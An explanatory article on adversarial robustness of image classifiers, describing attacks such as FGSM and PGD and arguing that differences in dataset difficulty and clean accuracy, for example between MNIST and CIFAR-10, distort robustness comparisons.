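# How dataset difficulty and chance levels distort comparisons of adversarial robustness

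## What does it mean to compare adversarial robustness across datasets?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class on the list and return the class with the highest score. To train a network, developers feed it labelled pictures and adjust its internal weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the right class gets a low score.

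An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The change can be too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that GoogLeNet, a large network at the time, changed its label for a photograph when each pixel value moved by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

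Researchers limit an attack by fixing a perturbation size, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make to an image. They scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and measure the change with a norm, a rule for turning thousands of pixel changes into one number. The L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single value, so ε = 0.1 under L∞ lets every value move up or down by a tenth of the full range. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the L0 norm counts how many values changed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands faint changes spread over the whole picture may be much weaker against strong changes to a few pixels, so the choice of norm matters.

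### Attacks, and training against them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in the same paper, makes its change in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss. It then moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

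Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so moving each by 0.03 shifts the total by about 92m. In their test, a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error at ε = 0.25.

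Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step moves the image further than ε from the original, the attack pulls it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack usually starts from a random point inside that region. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

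Adversarial training is training on attacked images so that the model learns to resist attack. At each step an attack perturbs a batch of training images against the network as it currently stands, the images keep their right labels, and the optimiser lowers the loss on the altered versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

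minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation. The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images three years earlier and cut a digit classifier's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test also used FGSM, so the improvement may not hold against other attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM images of small photographs, it classified 95.1% correctly under FGSM (more than the 90.3% on unaltered images) but 0.0% under PGD. The network had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. Any robustness figure therefore depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes it too high.

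### Accuracy as a function of ε

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack of a given size ε. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the accuracy curve f(ε), where f(0) is clean accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues define the curve using d, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify a given test image. The value f(ε) is the share of test images for which d is greater than ε. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack has d = 0, so it counts as a failure at every ε, in the same way as an image misclassified because of an attack. Real attacks can miss the smallest perturbation and so overestimate d, which means a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

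To see how to read such a plot, consider a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, using PGD at ε = 0.3 under L∞. Its accuracy is 98.8% at ε = 0 and 89.3% at ε = 0.3 under their strongest PGD attack, so perturbations of that size make it misclassify nine or ten more digits in every hundred. The curve drops steeply shortly after 0.3. By 0.5 no defence can work, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey. With ordinary training, the same network starts slightly higher, at 99.2%, but falls to 6.4% under plain FGSM at ε = 0.3.

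That last figure is below the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the image. With K equally common classes, chance is 1/K, or 10% for ten digits. An attack can push f(ε) below chance because it steers the model towards wrong answers, whereas random guesses are sometimes right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for the field, recommends extending the plot to values of ε large enough for accuracy to reach 0%.

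### Which things vary, and which stay fixed

Most published comparisons test two models on the same dataset. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, tests every entry for a given dataset with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, at one ε. Because both models get the same images, the difficulty of the images cannot favour either. The ranking can still depend on the choice of ε, since two models' curves can cross, so that the better model at one ε is the worse at another. Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from the benchmark's reference value under L2 shifted 17 defences by at least five places. Reporting the area under the whole curve avoids picking one ε, but the area also depends on clean accuracy, which is where the curve starts. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that when the area is used to rate attacks, this dependence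 prevents a fair comparison across models with different clean accuracy.

A different comparison keeps the architecture and training recipe fixed and trains one network on each of two datasets. The aim is to find out which network is harder to fool. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) asked whether a network trained on digits is more robust than one trained on objects. They asked because people use classifiers in self-driving cars, radiology and military surveillance, and those who deploy them would want to know which kinds of image, if any, make models fragile.

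The best-known case comes from medicine. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that diagnose from retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. They concluded that such networks "can be more vulnerable" than networks for everyday photographs, meaning that a smaller perturbation is enough to fool them. They attributed this partly to the complex textures of some medical images, but mostly to the use of networks too large for the medical task. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) omits the qualifier "can be" and repeats the conclusion as a finding that medical images are "significantly more vulnerable".

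One can also keep the images and change only the task. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, allows this because every image has both a fine label out of 100 (such as "otter") and a coarse label out of 20 ("aquatic mammals"). But these two tasks have different chance levels, 1% and 5%. Kunhardt and colleagues avoided this problem by building a dataset in which each image is an equal blend of a digit and a photograph. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the object, each with ten possible answers. If the two networks differ in robustness, the images alone cannot explain the difference.

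### Two datasets with ten classes each

The digits and photographs in these experiments come from two widely used collections. The digits come from MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*), which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels, with the digit centred and scaled to a standard size. Employees of the US Census Bureau wrote half of the digits, and high-school students, whose writing is harder to recognise, wrote the other half.

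CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to Krizhevsky in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test set has exactly 1,000 images from each of ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. MNIST also has ten classes, the digits, which are close to equally common. Random guessing would therefore score about 10% on either dataset. Because both also use tiny images, they seem natural to compare.

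Published results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 often use different attack sizes. Mądry and colleagues report that their adversarially trained networks had 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on MNIST, but only by 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The attack did far less damage on MNIST even though the limit was about ten times larger, but we can't tell from these two figures how much less it would have done at equal ε.

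Kunhardt and colleagues removed that difference and several others. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels so that the same architecture could take both datasets. They trained 20 networks of each type per dataset, starting each MNIST network from the same random weights as a paired CIFAR-10 network. They used the same optimiser and settings for both datasets, and attacked the networks using FGSM at the same nine values of ε, from 0 to 0.3.

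Even so, the two networks start from different accuracies. The first figure of their paper shows ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, reaching around 99% on MNIST and peaking around 80% on CIFAR-10 under the same training. The two accuracy curves are 19 percentage points apart at ε = 0, before any attack. An attack that took the same number of points from both would leave MNIST 19 points ahead at every ε, and a reader who looked only at robust accuracy would conclude that the MNIST network is more robust. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute the problem to some datasets being "more discriminable than others", whatever the model. To correct for this, they divide each curve by its accuracy at ε = 0.

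Switching from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes what a network learns to recognise, from digits to objects, but it also changes discriminability, meaning how well the classes can be told apart using the images. Discriminability is therefore a confound when comparing how well networks withstand perturbation after learning each task, because it can produce a difference in robustness by itself. Matching weights and optimisers establishes that the difference comes from the dataset or its task, but not which property of the dataset is responsible.

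It is unclear how much of the 19-point gap comes from the images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 can go well above 80%. Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% by ordinary training of a wide network from the same family, helped by random crops and flips of the training images, which Kunhardt and colleagues left out. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from a training recipe that was good enough for digits but not for photographs. In the table that LeCun and colleagues keep, though, a one-layer linear classifier has an error rate of only 12% on MNIST, lower than ResNet50's on CIFAR-10 here, so some of the gap surely comes from the images.

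Ease of classification is harder to deal with than most confounds because it may also be a real source of robustness. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, reports that a large distance between classes is good for robustness, since an attacker then needs a larger perturbation to move an image from one class into another. Well-separated digits could therefore raise accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0, before any attack, and also slow its decline as ε grows. Only the slower decline is resistance to attack, but robust accuracy at a single ε combines both effects.

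## Why are some image datasets easier to classify, whatever the model?

Kunhardt and colleagues treat the difference in difficulty between MNIST and CIFAR-10 as "independent of model observers", but their evidence is the accuracy of networks they trained themselves. Accuracy also depends on the model and how it was trained, so attributing the difference to the datasets requires either a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the model under test or evidence that very different models do poorly on the same images. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly divides existing measures of an image's difficulty into those that use the data, such as the image's similarity to others, and those that use the model's behaviour, such as its loss.

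### Overlap between classes and wrong labels

No classifier can avoid every error. Suppose a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9, and 60% of the people who write such a scrawl mean a 4. The best possible classifier answers "4" and is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable errors over the whole data distribution. With two classes, and η(x) for the probability that image x belongs to class 1, it is

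Bayes error = average over x of min{ η(x), 1 − η(x) }

With more than two classes, the Bayes error is the average of one minus the probability of the likeliest class. Wrong labels also raise the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of two classes that do not overlap, but whose labels flip at random with a fixed probability. If 3% of labels flip, a perfect classifier's predictions will differ from 3% of the labels, so the Bayes error is 3%.

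This definition doesn't depend on a model, but nobody knows η(x) for a real photograph. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error by having many people label each image and using the share who choose class 1 as an estimate of η(x). The estimated error is the minority share, averaged over all images. If the labellers all agree on 90 images out of 100 and split 80 to 20 on the other ten, the estimate is 10 × 0.2 / 100 = 2%.

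They applied this to Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST, with its ten classes merged into two. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and a standard network had an error of 3.85% on labels drawn from the same votes, so it had little room to improve. On CIFAR-10 the method gave an impossible result, because a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, had a test error below the estimated Bayes error. The Vision Transformer's error is 0.05% when the task is to separate animals from vehicles. Ishida and colleagues attribute the impossible result to how people labelled the images. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for each class by name and shrank the photographs afterwards, but the roughly 50 people who voted on each image saw only the shrunken version and were less sure what it showed.

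Ushio and colleagues adjust the votes to fit the original labels and get much more plausible estimates. But they also show that some adjustments that look statistically sound can give an estimate of 50% when the true Bayes error is zero. So in practice, an estimate of the Bayes error still depends on who judged the images and how.

A good classifier gives a simpler check, because the Bayes error can't be higher than any classifier's error, apart from sampling error in the test set. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, list the best accuracies at the time as 99.84% on MNIST and 99.37% on CIFAR-10. These figures may be slightly too high, because many teams had tuned models against the same test sets. Even so, the CIFAR-10 figure implies a Bayes error of roughly 0.6% or less. Overlap and wrong labels therefore explain less than one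 of the 19 percentage points between the two ResNet50 networks of Kunhardt and colleagues. The rest is difficulty that a better model, a better training method or more data could remove.

### Spread within a class and distance between classes

Classes that don't overlap can still be hard to learn if the images within each class vary a lot and the classes lie close together. Cats appear in any pose against any background, while most handwritten 1s are a single stroke. Measuring this requires a distance between images. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, use the distance between features, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from an image before it scores the classes. They call a dataset fine-grained if images of the same class lie far apart compared with images of different classes, and they require three things of any measure of granularity,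 on which a higher score means coarser and so easier classes:

- Granularity consistency: shrinking distances within classes and stretching distances between classes never lowers the score.
- Isomorphism invariance: renaming the classes leaves the score unchanged.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.

Three of their five measures use medoids. The medoid of a class is its most central image, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. The Fisher ratio is

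Fisher = (average distance between the medoids of two classes) / (average distance from an image to the medoid of its own class)

RankM, another of the three, uses only the order of distances. For each image i, sort the medoids of all K classes from nearest to farthest, and let Rᵢ be the position of the image's own class in that list. With n images,

RankM = 1 − [ K / (n(K − 1)) ] · Σᵢ (1 − 1/Rᵢ)

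This equals 1 if every image is nearest to its own medoid, and 0 if its own medoid is always the farthest.

In a small example, a single number describes each image. Class A has images at 0, 1 and 4, class B at 5, 6 and 7, and class C at 10, 11 and 12. The medoids are 1, 6 and 11. On average, the medoids are 6.67 apart and images are 0.89 from their own class's medoid, so the Fisher ratio is 7.5. Only the image at 4 is closer to another class's medoid than to its own, which gives it rank 2. RankM is therefore 1 − (3/18) · (1/2) = 0.917.

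Moving class C a hundred units further away raises the Fisher ratio to 82.5, although classes A and B are as easy to confuse as before. RankM stays at 0.917.

Both measures satisfy all three requirements, so the requirements are not enough to pick out a good measure. Cui and colleagues added a practical test. They started with the 20 coarse classes of CIFAR-100 and split them into fine ones, one coarse class at a time. Each split makes the dataset finer, so the score should fall each time. Four of their five measures fell steadily, but the Fisher ratio did not. They chose RankM because it changed smoothly, varied little and took little computation. But Xiong and colleagues noted in 2023 that class separation still had no standard measure.

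Across CIFAR-10 and versions of CIFAR-100 with different numbers of classes, RankM has a correlation of 0.998 with classification accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is not very surprising, because RankM is itself close to an accuracy. With two classes, it equals the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest medoid. With more classes, it adds partial credit for near misses. Since the distances come from a neural network, the correlation mostly shows that two classifiers built on network features have trouble with the same sets of labels. Most of the data points also share the same photographs, so the result is better evidence about labels than about images.

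### How finely the labels divide the images

Changing only the labels can make a dataset harder to classify. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks on the same photographs with coarse and fine labels. On CIFAR-100, their network's accuracy fell only about four points, from 85.04% with 20 classes to 81.15% with 100.

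Which classes a dataset has can matter more than how many. When Chen and colleagues kept only the ten animal groups of CIFAR-100, such as fish and reptiles, accuracy was 81.42%. Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with a similar wide network on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since each animal group has 2,500 training images and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Each group also combines five kinds of animal, so its images vary more, and several groups consist of furry mammals that look alike.

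The labels used in training affect accuracy even when the test question stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and it had 98.42% accuracy. A network trained on all ten classes but graded only on animal versus vehicle had 99.20%, and it still beat the first network when trained on less than 40% of the images. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer labels lead a network to learn more features.

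A dataset can also be fine-grained in some places and coarse in others. CUB-200, a standard fine-grained test, contains photographs of 200 bird species. Cui and colleagues found 46 of these species that together are no finer than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on a coarse subset of the birds were also harder to fool than those trained on a fine one. The finest pairs of classes in the CIFAR datasets were cat and dog, otter and seal, and boy and girl, which people also find relatively hard to tell apart.

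### Intrinsic dimension and the number of training images

Even a small colour image has thousands of pixel values, but the images in a dataset vary in far fewer ways. Handwritten 1s, for example, differ mainly in slant, length and thickness. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how its images vary.

Pope and colleagues estimate it from distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as r to the power d. When d is large, most neighbours therefore lie near the outer edge, at almost equal distances. Let Tⱼ(x) be the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is

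d = 1 / [ average of log( Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x) ) over all images x and over j = 1, …, k − 1 ]

Suppose k = 3 and an image's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 4, 7 and 10. The logarithms of 10/4 and 10/7 are 0.92 and 0.36, and the reciprocal of their mean gives an estimate of 1.6 dimensions. If the neighbours lie at 8, 9 and 10 instead, the estimate is 6.1.

Pope and colleagues tested the method on images from a generator with only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. They then applied it to well-known datasets, and the table shows their results for k = 10. Other values of k change the estimates but not the order of these five datasets.

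| Dataset | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Best accuracy by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12 | 99.84% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs, 1,000 classes) | 43 | 88.55% |

These datasets differ in many ways besides dimension, so the table alone can't show that dimension makes them hard. In a second experiment, Pope and colleagues varied the intrinsic dimension while keeping the classes, image size and network the same. They generated images of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, and set the dimension to 16, 32, 64 or 128 by fixing some of the generator's inputs. The higher the dimension, the more training images the network needed to reach a given test error. Changing the image size from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the dimension held at 128, made almost no difference to the number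 of images needed.

The typical distance from a new image to the nearest of N training images shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the dataset's dimension. Halving that distance therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many images, which is about 4,000 times as many at MNIST's dimension of 12 and about 34 million times as many at CIFAR-10's dimension of 25. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) uses this relationship to derive a bound on a network's test loss that shrinks at the same rate. Networks learn CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images, so the formula is far too pessimistic to predict how much data they need. But it does suggest why networks learn digits much better from similar amounts of data (about 6,000 images per class in MNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR-10).

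Intrinsic dimension does not depend on labels, which limits what it can explain. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower dimension than CIFAR-10 but is harder, with ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Konz and Mazurowski found that networks did much worse on radiology images than on natural images when dimension and training-set size were similar. They suggest this is because medical images with different labels can look more alike, a property they call label sharpness.

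The same objection applies to measures based on file compression. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) packs each dataset into a single image file and rates datasets that compress less as more complex. MNIST scores low and Food-101, a set of food photographs, scores high. Randomly shuffling MNIST's labels would leave its compressed size unchanged, but no network could then learn to predict the labels of new digits.

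### Do different models find the same images hard?

If difficulty is a property of the data, models with different designs should fail on the same images. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained groups of networks on ImageNet and scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over the course of training. An image that most networks learn early gets a high score. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much weaker design, was still 0.87. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

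*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a Vision Transformer, an adversarially trained network and a model trained on images paired with text. At least ten of the 11 classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and at least ten misclassified another 11.5%. If 11 models were each right on 70% of images and made their errors independently, at least ten would be right on about 11% of images, and at least ten would be wrong on only about two of the 50,000.

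Wrong labels explain only a small part of this agreement. Much of the difference in difficulty is also visible to people, who picked the easier image 81.4% of the time when shown one that the networks always got right and one that the networks always got wrong.

But models agree less on images of middling difficulty. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong, many pairs of models agreed on the remaining images hardly more than expected by chance. Which of these images are hard depends largely on the model.

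Hacohen and colleagues also tested AdaBoost, a different kind of learner that combines many simple linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the order in which it learned images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the order for neural networks. The correlation fell to 0.05 when AdaBoost used a network's features instead of pixels, even though its accuracy rose a great deal. On some artificial datasets, such as striped patches in overlapping classes, even networks of identical design shared no clear order. The shared order therefore seems to arise when neural networks learn natural images, and does not extend to every learner.

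Newer work on whole datasets has found a similar pattern. *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (Nabizadeh Shahre Babak, Koohestani and colleagues, 2026) used 58 measures of complexity, computed for 56 image datasets, to predict the accuracy of 15 classifiers, most of them older methods such as decision trees. For 11 of the 15, the average error on datasets held back for testing was between 2 and 7 percentage points. Some of this success is trivial, because one of the measures was the number of classes, and every classifier tends to score higher when there are fewer classes. The measures predicted a dataset's overall difficulty fairly well, but they were much less reliable for predicting which classifier would do best on it. The predicted ranking of the classifiers was right only 40 to 50% of the time.

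### What "independent of the model" can mean

All the measures above except the Bayes error and file compression require choosing a distance between images. Cui and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by computing RankM for seven fine-grained datasets with features from several types of network. The scores changed, but the datasets stayed in the same order, with aircraft photographs always the finest and dog photographs always the coarsest.

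But all of those networks had learned their features from ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds. When Cui and colleagues used a network trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photos of wild plants and animals, the dog dataset became much finer and a dataset of North American birds became much coarser. They compare this to human expertise, since bird species that look the same to most people look different to a birdwatcher. Image quality also matters, as adding noise and lowering the resolution moved the bird dataset from coarser to finer than the datasets of aircraft, cars and food.

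Intrinsic dimension and label sharpness, which Konz and Mazurowski describe as "model-independent", are calculated without a trained network, but they depend on the choice to compare images pixel by pixel. Moving a handwritten digit three pixels to the left changes many pixel values but leaves the digit the same. Such a shift affects a convolutional network much less than it affects pixel distance, because the network applies the same filters at every position.

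Only the Bayes error of a labelled dataset is strictly independent of the model, and it accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. But there is good evidence that many of the same images are easiest or hardest for neural networks of very different designs, and that when two datasets differ greatly in difficulty, the same one is harder across these designs. MNIST is easier than CIFAR-10 in this weaker sense.

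However, the size of the gap depends on the model. It is 19 points for Kunhardt and colleagues' ResNet50 networks, about 4 for Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks, and less than half a point for the best models of 2021.

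## How can an easier dataset make a model look more robust?

Images that the model gets wrong without any attack count as failures at every ε, so the accuracy curve is a product:

f(ε) = f(0) × (share of correctly classified images with d > ε)

As before, d is the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. The share in brackets determines how fast the curve falls from clean accuracy, f(0). That share depends on how far the correctly classified images lie from the decision boundary, the border in the space of possible images where the model's predicted class changes.

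An easier dataset can increase both factors. The model classifies more images correctly before any perturbation, and a larger share of those images lie too far from the decision boundary for a small perturbation to push them across.

### Two overlapping classes

Suppose each image is a single number, x. Half the images belong to class A, whose values follow a normal distribution with mean +m and standard deviation 1. The other half belong to class B, with mean −m and the same standard deviation. The classifier answers A if x is above 0 and B if it is below.

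An attack of size ε moves every value by ε towards the other class, so an image from class A becomes x − ε. The classifier still gets it right if x − ε is above 0. Since x − ε has mean m − ε, the probability of this is Φ(m − ε), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Class B is the mirror image of class A, so overall

f(ε) = Φ(m − ε)

Clean accuracy is 99% when m = 2.326 and 80% when m = 0.842. These are close to the accuracies of the ResNet50 networks that Kunhardt and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

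| ε | Easy dataset (m = 2.326) | Hard dataset (m = 0.842) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 63.4% | 33 |
| 1 | 90.8% | 43.7% | 47 |
| 1.5 | 79.6% | 25.5% | 54 |
| 2 | 62.8% | 12.3% | 50 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 1.5% | 23 |

At ε = 1, the attack moves every image by one standard deviation in both datasets, but the classifier keeps 92% of its clean accuracy on the easy dataset and only 55% on the hard one. The classifier is the same in both cases, with its threshold at 0, so the difference comes entirely from the data. Using a better classifier wouldn't raise robust accuracy either. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that for two equally common classes of this kind, the rule with the highest clean accuracy also has the highest robust accuracy.

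The gap at ε = 1 is 47 points, and 19 of those were there before the attack. The other 28 arise because the attack flips more answers in the hard dataset. It flips the model's answers on correctly classified images within a distance of 1 from the boundary, which make up 8% of the easy dataset and 36% of the hard one.

The gap is widest near ε = 1.6 and then shrinks, because accuracy on the hard dataset has little further to fall. So the same difference in difficulty can look large or small depending on the ε a researcher picks.

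An attack of size 1.484 lowers accuracy on the easy dataset to 80%, and as the attack grows further, accuracy falls exactly as it does on the hard dataset from ε = 0. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves a general version of this for two normally distributed classes. The lowest error any classifier can reach under attack equals the lowest error without attack on a harder dataset, one whose class means are closer together.

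The example also covers linear classifiers with many pixels. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the clean accuracy of such a classifier as Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its score. The ratio μ/σ takes the place of m. Tiny changes add up, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. If a classifier sums 3,072 independent pixel values, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, raising every value by 0.0045 moves the sum by one standard deviation. Real pixels are not independent and neural networks are not linear, so the example shows the mechanism but can't predict the size of the gap between real datasets.

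### When clean accuracy and distance come apart

Low clean accuracy and a nearby decision boundary often go together, but not always. Flipping the labels of a random 19.4% of the easy dataset's test images lowers clean accuracy to 80%, the same as on the hard dataset. At ε = 1, however, accuracy falls only to 73%, compared with 44% on the hard dataset. The wrong labels lower clean accuracy, but the images that the classifier still gets right are as far from the boundary as before.

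Distance from the boundary can also change while clean accuracy stays the same. If we double every value in the easy dataset, the means move to ±4.652 and the standard deviation becomes 2. The classes overlap as much as before, so clean accuracy is still 99%. But every image is twice as far from the boundary, and an attack of size 1 leaves accuracy at 96.6% instead of 90.8%. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't determine how steeply accuracy falls as attacks get larger, which is a problem for any correction based on clean accuracy alone.

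### Similar and dissimilar birds

Cui and colleagues tested whether real networks are easier to fool when the classes are harder to tell apart. They made three subsets of 50 species each from the 200 bird species in CUB-200. The fine subset has species that look alike, the coarse subset has species that look different, and the third is random. They chose the fine and coarse subsets by computing RankM, their measure of class separation, for every pair of species.

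They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on each subset, and attacked the three resulting networks with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They divided the L2 size of each perturbation by the L2 size of the image and averaged the results. They also ran the attack with at most five steps instead of 50 and counted how many images the networks still classified correctly.

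| Subset | Mean relative perturbation needed | Accuracy after the short attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.0095 | 1.07% |
| Random | 0.0159 | 3.74% |
| Coarse | 0.0216 | 6.94% |

Fooling the network took a perturbation 2.3 times as large on the coarse subset as on the fine one. This comparison controls for much more than one between, say, chest X-rays and holiday photographs, because all the images are bird photographs from one collection, and the number of classes, the architecture, the initial training and the attack are the same.

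Cui and colleagues don't report clean accuracies alongside these results, so it is unclear how much of the difference existed before any attack. In a separate test without attacks, their networks did much worse on fine subsets than on coarse ones. If the averages count misclassified images as needing no perturbation, lower clean accuracy would reduce the figure for the fine subset. But lower accuracy probably can't explain the whole difference. If correctly classified birds were equally far from the boundary in both subsets, the ratio in the table would require the fine network to classify at most 44% of its test images correctly.

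The accuracies after the short attack are harder to interpret. The attack limits the number of steps rather than the size of the perturbation, so these accuracies are not points on a curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

Cui and colleagues also chose the species in a somewhat circular way. They measured class separation using the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, then trained and attacked the same kind of network. The fine subset consists of species whose features were already close together in this network, so it is not very surprising that the decision boundaries ended up close to images of those species. Attacking a different architecture would have been a stronger test.

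### Easy and hard images

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty with people. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, showed 4,771 photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, each followed by a masking pattern. For each photograph, 42 people picked the object's name from a list of 50. The researchers defined a photograph's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which at least half the viewers picked the right name.

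They then measured how large a perturbation it took to fool a ResNet-50 on each image. The perturbations were much smaller for images that people needed longer to recognise. The researchers included only images the network had classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the result. The hard images must have been closer to the decision boundary.

The relationship is weak for single images, though. Perturbation size combined with two other measurements from the network correctly predicted whether an image needed a short, medium or long viewing time in only 47.7% of cases.

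In an earlier workshop paper, *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* (2022), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues also found that images people recognise quickly were more robust. They measured robustness by the area under the accuracy curve, which combines clean accuracy with distance from the decision boundary. They also found that defences against attack helped much more on easy images than on hard ones. Standard test sets contain few hard images, so a defence can score well while doing little for the images that people find difficult.

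Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, show how much the choice of test images can change a robustness score. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three ImageNet networks all classified correctly. After they attacked these images with PGD at ε = 0.01, only 15,554, or 3.6%, were still classified correctly by all three networks.

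The three networks do well on these images because the researchers selected images that the networks do well on. The results for VGG-16 are more informative, because it played no part in the selection. On random ImageNet images, PGD at ε = 0.01 reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 70–72% to less than 1%. On the selected images, the same attack reduced it from 99% to 54%.

Pestana and colleagues also tested a defence called BaRT, which applies a random series of blurs, compressions and other changes to a picture before the network classifies it. Under the PGD attack, VGG-16 with BaRT had 55.4% accuracy on a sample of the selected images and 1.1% on a sample of non-robust ones. Without BaRT the figures were 54.3% and 0%, so the defence added only about one point on either set. Someone who saw just the 55.4% might think that BaRT works well.

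A classifier that used only texture statistics could tell robust images from others 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Robust images tended to have smaller brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. But *OTI* (2026), which proposes a way to predict an image's vulnerability without any model, links weaker texture to greater vulnerability. These findings conflict, so the role of texture is unclear.

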